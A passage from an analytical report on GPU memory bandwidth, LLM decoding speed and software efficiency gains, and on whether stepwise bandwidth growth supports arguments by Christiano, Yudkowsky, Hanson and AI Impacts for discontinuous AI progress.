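| 32 | 128 | 1,200 | 290 |
| 128 | 512 | 2,100 | 776 |

Increasing bandwidth sixteenfold makes the larger model nine times as fast, but the smaller one only 4.3 times as fast. Reading the smaller model from memory takes less time, so waiting accounts for more of its total time.

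Davies and colleagues also quadrupled the bandwidth of each chip, which made decoding about three times as fast. For this experiment, they assumed that each exchange among 128 chips takes only 0.2 microseconds, but their standard assumption for that many chips is 1.5 microseconds. With the standard value, by their formula, quadrupling the bandwidth would make the 405-billion-weight model only 1.7 times as fast. The chips would wait 0.57 milliseconds per token for exchanges across its 126 layers, compared with 0.72 milliseconds of reading at the original bandwidth. If an exchange took 10 microseconds, quadrupling the bandwidth would increase speed by less than 15%.

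The study also shows why few operators give one user a whole system. With the 70-billion-weight model on 128 chips, lowering each user's speed from 2,059 to 1,913 tokens per second let the system serve enough users to produce nearly 30 times as many tokens per watt. With only a few users, the chips used at most 1% of their arithmetic capacity for matrix multiplication.

Ma and Patterson reach a similar view of the problem in their review of inference hardware. They argue that chips with very high arithmetic speed are a poor match for decoding, and that links between chips should have shorter delays even at some cost in bandwidth, because the messages are small and frequent. They report no new measurements but compare four directions for research. Besides faster links, these are:

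- **High Bandwidth Flash.** A stack of flash memory could hold 512 GB, compared with 48 GB in a stack of HBM4, and read it at the same 1.6 TB/s. It would use up to twice the power.
- **Processing near memory.** Placing arithmetic circuits on a separate die close to the memory could give two to five times the usual bandwidth per watt.
- **Stacking memory and processor.** Vertical connections would no longer have to fit along the processor's edge, so there could be many more of them. Such a stack is harder to cool.

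High Bandwidth Flash would bring another jump in capacity but no gain in bandwidth. Reading a full stack would take about 0.3 seconds, so it suits models that use only a small part of their weights for each token. Flash also wears out with repeated writing, so key-value caches would have to stay in HBM.

### Software that reads fewer bytes

The decoding limit also rises when a model needs fewer bytes per token. These improvements come in steps too, and customers can often use them on chips they already own.

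On the RTX 4090, switching from 16-bit to 8-bit weights almost exactly halved the time per token, from 15.4 to 7.8 milliseconds. Going to 4 bits can halve it again if the software handles the smaller numbers efficiently. NVIDIA converted Llama 2 70B to 4 bits without retraining it. The B200 has 2.4 times the H100's bandwidth. In its first MLPerf results, 4-bit arithmetic helped it reach up to four times the H100's output, according to AIwire's *NVIDIA Blackwell Joins MLPerf Inference with Upgraded Performance Metrics* (2024).

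Developers can also remove weights. NVIDIA made Llama 2 70B 37% smaller by setting weights to zero in a fixed pattern, and an unchanged H100 system then produced 33% more tokens. That gain was larger than the H200's at equal power in the same round of MLPerf.

Shrinking the key-value cache matters most for long conversations. Llama 3 405B has 128 attention heads, the parts of each layer that look up earlier tokens, but they share eight sets of stored values, which makes the cache a sixteenth as large as it would otherwise be. DeepSeek-V3 instead stores a compressed version of these values. Davies and colleagues calculate that 32 users with 128,000 tokens each need about 1,000 GB of cache with Llama 3 405B and about 140 GB with DeepSeek-V3.

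A mixture-of-experts model divides many of its weights into groups, called experts, and uses only a few experts for each token. Mixtral 8x7B has 46.7 billion weights and uses 12.9 billion for each token, so for one user the chip reads less than a fifth as much as it does for a conventional model with 70 billion weights. Batching reduces this advantage because different users need different experts. DeepSeek-V3 chooses 8 of 256 experts in most layers, about 3%. If the choices are random, 32 users need 64% of the experts and 128 users need 98%. In MLPerf's offline test, eight H200s produced only 1.7 times as many tokens with Mixtral as with Llama 2 70B, though they had a lower power limit with Mixtral.

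Drafting uses arithmetic capacity that would otherwise be idle. A small model, or an extra part of the main one, predicts the next few tokens, and the main model checks all the predictions in a single pass. It keeps those before the first wrong one and then adds the next token. If each prediction is right 80% of the time, drafting three tokens produces an average of 2.95 tokens each time the weights are read. The actual gain is smaller because drafting takes time, and it shrinks as the number of users approaches the crossover.

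| Change | Gain | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit to 8-bit weights, one user | 2.0 | measured |
| Drafting three tokens, 80% correct, one user | up to 3.0 | calculated |
| Mixtral instead of a 70-billion-weight model, one user | up to 5.4 | calculated |
| One year of H100 software | 1.5 | measured |
| One MLPerf round of B300 software | up to 2.7 | measured |
| H200 to B200, same speed per user | 2.0–2.1 | measured |
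| B300 rack to Rubin rack | up to 3.7 | measured |

The H200–B200 comparison comes from SemiAnalysis, and NVIDIA reported the jump in B300 output in April 2026. By September, new software had added up to another 1.6 on some tests.

A single software improvement can therefore raise output as much as a new hardware generation, and several can arrive within one generation. But these gains are harder to repeat. A developer can't keep halving the number of bits, and software for a new chip improves quickly at first partly because the early versions are poor. Mixtral's gain also involves switching to a different model, which may give worse answers.

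### What a doubling of bandwidth adds

The table estimates how much output would grow if bandwidth doubled and nothing else changed.

| Workload | Output after doubling | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| One user, 70 billion weights on 8 chips | 1.9–2.0 times | Davies and colleagues' formula |
| One user, 405 billion weights on 128 chips | 1.1–1.8 times | same formula, with exchanges of 10 to 0.2 microseconds |
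| Many users, long conversations | about 2 times | reading time for weights and caches |
| Many users, short conversations | 1.1–1.2 times | H100 and H200 in MLPerf, 2025 |
| Prompt processing and training | about 1.0 times | operations per byte |

The third row assumes the number of users stays the same and each gets faster answers. If the operator instead holds the speed per user constant and the memory has room for more conversations, total output can more than double. The fourth row assumes output keeps responding to bandwidth as it did between the H100 and H200. That estimate is probably a little too high, because the H200's larger memory capacity also contributed to its lead.

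Few new processors change bandwidth alone. Rubin gained more arithmetic speed than bandwidth, so it should speed up training and prompt processing more than decoding for a single user.

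## Whether uneven bandwidth supports arguments for discontinuous AI progress

One reason to expect gradual progress in AI is that a dollar has bought steadily more arithmetic for decades. Memory bandwidth suggests an objection. It rises in steps, so if it is what holds AI back, a smooth curve for FLOP/s per dollar could hide sudden jumps in what AI can do. Written out, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

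1. Memory bandwidth limits the capability of AI systems.
2. Memory bandwidth grows in steps.
3. A step in bandwidth produces an equally large step in capability.
4. Smooth growth in FLOP/s per dollar therefore gives false assurance that AI will progress smoothly.

Capability here means how difficult a task an AI system can do, which is different from output, the number of tokens it produces.

### Testing the premises

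A model's capabilities depend mainly on its training, and arithmetic is the main limit on most training. Bandwidth matters more once the model is in use. Stratechery's *The Inference Shift*, from May 2026, describes reading the key-value cache as a serial step in which bandwidth matters. Faster decoding can add some capability, because models often solve harder problems when they reason for longer, and reinforcement learning also involves decoding. But the gains from longer reasoning usually diminish. Each doubling of its length tends to add about as much accuracy as the last, or less, and Rubin's 2.4-fold step in bandwidth is only about one and a quarter doublings.

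Bandwidth does grow in steps, but they are modest when measured in years. The P100 was 2.1 years ahead of trend and Rubin 1.4.

The weakest premise in these arguments is that a step in bandwidth produces an equally large step in capability. Doubling bandwidth hardly speeds up training, and it comes close to doubling output only when conversations are long or the chip serves a single user. New chips also take a year or more to replace old ones.

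The conclusion assumes that FLOP/s per dollar grows smoothly, which is only roughly true. NVIDIA's best GPUs scatter more widely around their trend in FLOP/s per dollar than in bandwidth per dollar. The performance per dollar of the chips that companies bought rose slowly until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled each year. If uneven hardware made AI progress uneven, some warning would already have been visible in the price-performance figures.

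### Bandwidth on AI Impacts' scale

AI Impacts examined 38 technological trends and found a jump of at least ten years' worth of progress in 20 of them, and of at least a century's worth in 15. But the researchers chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, and they warn that their result is at best a loose upper bound on how common jumps are. They found 88 jumps but judged only 20 of them robust, because many of the trends were too noisy or unclear for a departure from them to be meaningful.

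*Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (AI Impacts, 2018), which reviews arguments about artificial general intelligence, described the base rate of large jumps as extremely low. Grace (2020), also from AI Impacts, had more cases to draw on and concluded that such jumps were more common than she had thought, though still not very common.

The average trend in the collection had 0.001 large robust jumps per year. At that rate, NVIDIA's 19-year series would have about a 2% chance of containing one. Counted by data points, the rate was 1.4%, which gives a series of 14 eligible GPUs about an 18% chance. The absence of such a jump in bandwidth is unsurprising by either count.

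The table puts the bandwidth steps next to some of AI Impacts' cases.

| Event | What improved | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|
| First nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power per unit of weight | about 7,000 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of carrying a military payload across | 351 |
| First Cerebras wafer, 2019 | On-chip bandwidth, compared with GPUs' main memory | about 35 |
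| GB200 rack, 2024 | Bandwidth of a linked group of GPUs | 7–11 |
| Best chess program, 2007–2008 | Playing strength | 4–5 |
| P100, 2016 | Bandwidth of one GPU | 2.1 |
| Rubin, 2026 | Bandwidth of one GPU | 1.4 |

The positions of the Cerebras wafer and the GB200 rack depend largely on what they are compared with. The steps in single-GPU memory bandwidth are smaller than the jump in chess, which is well below the ten-year threshold.

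Bandwidth is also a different kind of metric from AI capability. In AI Impacts' classification, a chip's bandwidth would be a product feature, a useful characteristic that is only part of what the product is for. The 16 product features in the collection averaged 4.6 jumps each, while the other 22 trends averaged 0.7. AI capability is closer to what the group calls a performance proxy, a measure of roughly what the product is meant to achieve. The six performance proxies for products had only two jumps in total, neither as large as a century of progress at the previous rate. This is a small sample, but it fits the idea that features jump more easily than overall performance.

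Total bandwidth across the Atlantic is a close historical parallel to the installed stock of AI chips. Engineers add capacity one cable at a time, and they switched from copper to optical fibre. Even so, AI Impacts found no jump in the total equal to ten years of progress between 1956 and 2018.

Grace found a sharp change in the growth rate in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. A jump can therefore be an early sign of faster growth, which supports people who worry about jumps. Bandwidth may have followed this pattern after the switch to HBM, but there are too few data points to establish this.

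### What Christiano, Yudkowsky and Hanson argue

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made a widely discussed case for continuity in the essay "Takeoff speeds" (2018). He predicts that world output will double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. World output currently doubles about every 25 years, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. Christiano therefore expects growth to rise from about 3% a year to 19% for several years before it reaches 100%.

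Christiano's main reason for expecting gradual progress is that developers will build a slightly worse AI before they build an extremely powerful one, and the worse one will already have large effects. If a company can raise money for a system that could take over the world, someone could have raised half as much six months earlier for a less powerful one that would still transform it. Christiano accepts that features nobody is trying to improve can change very fast, but developers want usefulness above all, so it should improve gradually. On this view, humans are so much more capable than chimpanzees because evolution never selected chimpanzees for usefulness in our sense.

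Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, replied to the essay passage by passage in 2021 and then debated it with Christiano. Yudkowsky agrees that every powerful system has precursors but denies that a precursor with 95% of the technology must have even 10% of the impact. His example is the first nuclear reactor, which was almost critical an hour before it became critical. If each neutron produces 0.999 new ones, a chain reaction shrinks about 22,000-fold over 10,000 generations, but if each produces 1.001, it grows about 22,000-fold. Yudkowsky thinks AI that improves AI could have a similar threshold.

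The economist Robin Hanson calls innovation "lumpy" to the extent that its value arrives in a few large advances. His Overcoming Bias blog post *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness* (2018) argues that most of the value comes from many small innovations. It proposes a test using citations, which are distributed similarly in most research fields. If machine learning were unusually lumpy, a few of its papers should collect an unusually large share of citations. Yudkowsky had presented AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go without human examples, as evidence of lumpiness. Hanson replied that one large advance, like one large earthquake, should hardly change anyone's estimate of the overall distribution, although two large advances in a row would be stronger evidence.

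In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), Hanson says that the best locomotive available did not improve exactly smoothly over time, but even the largest jumps were a small part of the total progress. Hanson adds that big ideas usually need many small complementary ones before they work well. HBM fits this description, since most of its advantage over GDDR built up after 2016. Hanson also put human-level AI at least a century away, which looks far too long in 2026, but the point about innovation does not depend on that estimate.

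Hanson's main concern is whether one team could suddenly get far ahead of the rest. *How Lumpy AI Services?* (Overcoming Bias, 2019) calls this unlikely because innovation is rarely lumpy enough, and in *What are reasonable AI fears?* (2023) Hanson still describes very lumpy advances as quite rare. Steps in memory bandwidth are even less likely to produce such a lead, because the same three companies supply memory to the whole industry and NVIDIA's and AMD's HBM4 accelerators differ in bandwidth by only 2%.

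### How much these positions depend on hardware

| Source | Expectation | Role of hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | Gradual but accelerating change | Very large investment, no jump needed |
| Yudkowsky | Abrupt change | More of the same GPUs once a design works |
| Hanson | Many small advances, spread across many teams | None in the argument about lumpiness |
| AI Impacts, 2018 | No special reason to expect a jump | Left for later |

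None of these positions relies on uneven growth in memory bandwidth. Yudkowsky comes closest to a hardware argument. He imagines a working design that runs some thoughts 10,000 times as fast, and that its developers enlarge 100-fold by adding 100 times as many GPUs. They would do this by buying existing chips, so the enlargement would be possible even if the bandwidth of every chip since 2007 had been exactly on trend.

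The 2018 review by AI Impacts considers whether extra hardware could produce a jump in AI progress. It argues that if more hardware brought outsized gains, developers would already be using a great deal of it, unless the opportunity had appeared suddenly. A new generation of memory is a small opportunity of this kind, but the review leaves jumps in hardware to "a forthcoming section".

Christiano predicted that before the most dramatic changes, chip manufacturing would expand hugely, its inputs would become much more expensive, and annual spending would reach trillions of dollars. Yudkowsky called such a picture "pretty darn prohibited" by the opposing model. NVIDIA's data-centre sales are now about $430 billion a year, and the price of HBM may double in 2027. Sales are still short of trillions, but the situation is closer to what Christiano described. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*,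 a more recent essay, also favours continuity, arguing that AI's contribution to its own development is real but doesn't lead to a fast takeoff.

Some recent work gives memory a central role, but it concerns capacity rather than bandwidth. Nesov argues in *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* that developers have little reason to keep their largest models much smaller than the hardware can serve efficiently. The cost of a mixture-of-experts model depends mostly on the weights it uses for each token and on the key-value cache, so developers can keep increasing the total number of weights until the model becomes difficult to serve. *Token economics* (2026) likewise holds that the memory of a linked group of chips limits the total number of weights. By this reasoning, the move from servers with eight GPUs to racks with 72 could have allowed a sudden increase in model size.

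*Token economics* also shows why the effect on capability would be much smaller. It cites research in which a model with 64 times as many total weights needed only about a quarter as many active weights for the same quality. Since 4 is the cube root of 64, a rough rule is that efficiency grows with the cube root of the total number of weights. A rack of 72 B200s has about 12 times the memory of a server with eight H200s, which by this rule would increase efficiency by a factor of 2.3. Rubin's racks have 1.5 times the memory of those with B200s, which would increase it by a factor of about 1.14. The rule extrapolates far from one result on small models, but it indicates how much smaller the gain in efficiency would be than the increase in memory.

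### An upper bound on the effect of one step

Even if bandwidth were the only limit on AI, a step could add only so much. For a given set of requests, a chip's output cannot exceed either of two limits:

output = the smaller of (FLOP/s ÷ operations per token) and (bandwidth ÷ bytes per token)

If memory bandwidth rises 2.4-fold and nothing else changes, a chip's output can rise at most 2.4-fold. It rises less if the chip reaches its arithmetic limit first. For example, if the chip was using two thirds of its arithmetic capacity before the step, its output can rise only 1.5-fold.

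Total shipped bandwidth has been growing by a factor of 4.1 a year. Even if every chip in the world were replaced overnight with one that improved on it by as much as Rubin improves on the B200, the total would be only about seven months ahead of trend. Putting it ten years ahead would take an overnight increase by a factor of 1.3 million.

Rubin's arithmetic speed is 3.5 times the B200's, a larger increase than in its bandwidth. By the same reasoning, the combined gain is at most a factor of 3.5, about as much as total bandwidth grows in eleven months.

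Real systems can gain even more because their makers improve everything at once. *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72?* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) reports that early Rubin racks running the language model DeepSeek R1 delivered 5.4 times the performance per megawatt of GB200 racks and five times the performance per dollar, and attributes the gains to NVIDIA designing the parts of the system together. A 5.4-fold improvement everywhere would equal about 14 months of growth in total bandwidth. That improvement would matter a great deal to the industry, but bandwidth accounts for only part of it.

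### The speed of a single chain of reasoning

Total output is the wrong measure for some purposes. A mathematician working on a long proof can't finish ten times as fast by hiring nine others if each step depends on the last. An AI that reasons one token at a time has the same problem, so a faster chip might help it where more chips could not.

Operators can gain some of this speed by splitting a model across more chips. In the formula by Davies and colleagues, the time to read the weights depends on the number of chips multiplied by the bandwidth of each, so memory that is 2.4 times as fast shortens that time as much as 2.4 times as many chips would. Faster memory has an advantage only because larger groups of chips spend longer exchanging results.

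The table applies the formula to one user of Llama 3 405B and a step of Rubin's size.

| | 8 chips | 128 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Reading time per token (ms) | 11.5 | 0.72 |
| Waiting time per token (ms) | 0.1 | 0.57 |
| Tokens per second | 86 | 776 |
| Tokens per second with 2.4 times the bandwidth | 204 | 1,150 |
| Gain | 2.4 | 1.5 |

With eight chips, the operator could get nearly the same gain by using about 20 instead. With 128, adding chips and using faster memory both help less, because waiting already takes almost half the time. *Serving Intelligence*, a talk about the same kind of model, similarly concludes that reaching 50,000 to 100,000 tokens per second will take new algorithms and more flexible hardware, including better ways to synchronise chips.

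Running thoughts 10,000 times as fast, as in Yudkowsky's example, would take between ten and eleven steps of Rubin's size, or about 19 years at one step every 22 months.

Fast serial reasoning is also possible without better HBM. Cerebras's current wafer has existed since 2024 and has about 1,000 times Rubin's bandwidth. Its small memory makes it expensive to use for large models, but a company that valued a single fast chain of reasoning highly enough could link many wafers. The first Cerebras wafer, in 2019, was the largest jump in bandwidth on record, and it produced no visible jump in AI capability.

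The benefit of a faster chain also depends on what else the AI has to wait for. If generating text takes half of a research project's time and running experiments takes the other half, generating text 2.4 times as fast speeds up the whole project by a factor of 1.4. If generating text takes 90% of the time, the factor is 2.1.

### When a small step crosses a threshold

A modest improvement can have a large effect if it makes something possible for the first time. Grace gives the example of the first non-stop transatlantic flight. Aeroplanes had been getting faster and flying further for years, but their speed made no difference to the record for crossing the Atlantic until they could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. When two pilots managed it in 1919, they travelled about four times as fast as the best ocean liner.

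Chips can show similar behaviour when users insist on a certain speed. Suppose a group of chips spends a share *f* of the time allowed for each token on reading weights, and the rest on reading the users' key-value caches. If bandwidth rises by a factor *s* and the speed per user stays the same, the number of users can grow by:

(*s* − *f*) ÷ (1 − *f*)

| Share of time spent on weights | Growth in users from a 2.4-fold step |
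|---|---|
| 10% | 2.6-fold |
| 50% | 3.8-fold |
| 90% | 15-fold |

This is consistent with the upper bound, which compares the same set of requests before and after the step. A small gain in speed can let a chip serve many more users when the load is close to the old chip's limit, provided the memory can hold their caches.

However, two chips can often do the work of one faster chip, so the operator did not need a new chip to avoid the situation in the last row. Spreading the model over four times as many of the old chips would reduce the share of time spent on weights from 90% to 22.5%. Each chip could then serve almost eight times as many users, less any loss from waiting. After that, a 2.4-fold increase in bandwidth would multiply the number of users per chip by only 2.8.

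The 2018 review argues more generally that a threshold in usefulness can make performance jump without a similar jump in value for money. In its imaginary example, guns become 100 times more useful once their bullets reach 500 metres per second, so manufacturers would be willing to spend up to almost 100 times as much to reach that speed. Bullet speeds might then jump, but buyers would pay so much for the first fast guns that value for money would hardly change. Similarly, if a service needs 2.4 times the bandwidth of a B200 and is worth several times what it costs to run now, someone can run it on more B200s before Rubin arrives.

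This answer fails where a device has room for only one chip, as a small robot might. But even there, Rubin's step would bring the crossing forward by at most 1.4 years compared with the trend.

A threshold in self-improvement is harder to dismiss, because its effects might have no obvious limit, but smooth hardware progress would cross it as surely as a step would. Going from 0.999 to 1.001 in Yudkowsky's example is an increase of 0.2%. If the corresponding factor for AI rose in proportion to total bandwidth, growth at 4.1 times a year would produce that increase in about half a day. The argument for an abrupt change therefore depends on whether the threshold exists.

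### Idle arithmetic

Another reply is that slow memory leaves arithmetic circuits idle, so relieving the bottleneck could suddenly make a large amount of unused capacity available. A B200 serving one user with 8-bit weights uses only about 0.3% of its arithmetic capacity.

However, the share of a chip's arithmetic circuits in use rises only in proportion to memory bandwidth. With 2.4 times the bandwidth, the same chip would use about 0.8% of its circuits when serving one user. Keeping them all busy would take 313 times the original bandwidth, or about 22 years of growth at 29.6% a year. Rubin itself uses only about 0.2%, because its arithmetic speed grew more than its bandwidth.

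Operators already use much of the chips' idle arithmetic capacity by processing many users' requests together, so the least capacity is left unused where demand is highest. Long conversations are the main exception.

Better software could put the reserve to use faster than better memory can. In the comparison by Davies and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3 needed about a seventh as much key-value cache as Llama 3 405B to serve the same users. If cache reads were the only limit, a sevenfold reduction would raise output by the same amount as 17 months of growth in total bandwidth. Once they had trained such a model, developers could deploy it on much of the installed stock of chips within weeks. It is therefore a more plausible source of a sudden gain than a new memory standard, although reading the weights would limit the gain.

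### Steps that everyone can see coming

AI Impacts studies jumps partly because sudden progress is more likely to catch people unprepared and to shift power. But steps in memory bandwidth usually come with long notice. JEDEC published the doubling of HBM4's data wires in July 2024, 25 months before NVIDIA shipped the first Rubin racks for revenue in August 2026. Grace similarly argues that someone who tracked the speed of rockets could have predicted the jump that came with intercontinental missiles, because a rocket must travel far faster than an aeroplane to coast across an ocean.

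The advance notice was imperfect, since NVIDIA's original plan for Rubin put the chip's bandwidth about a third too low. That gap equals a little over three months of growth in total shipped bandwidth.
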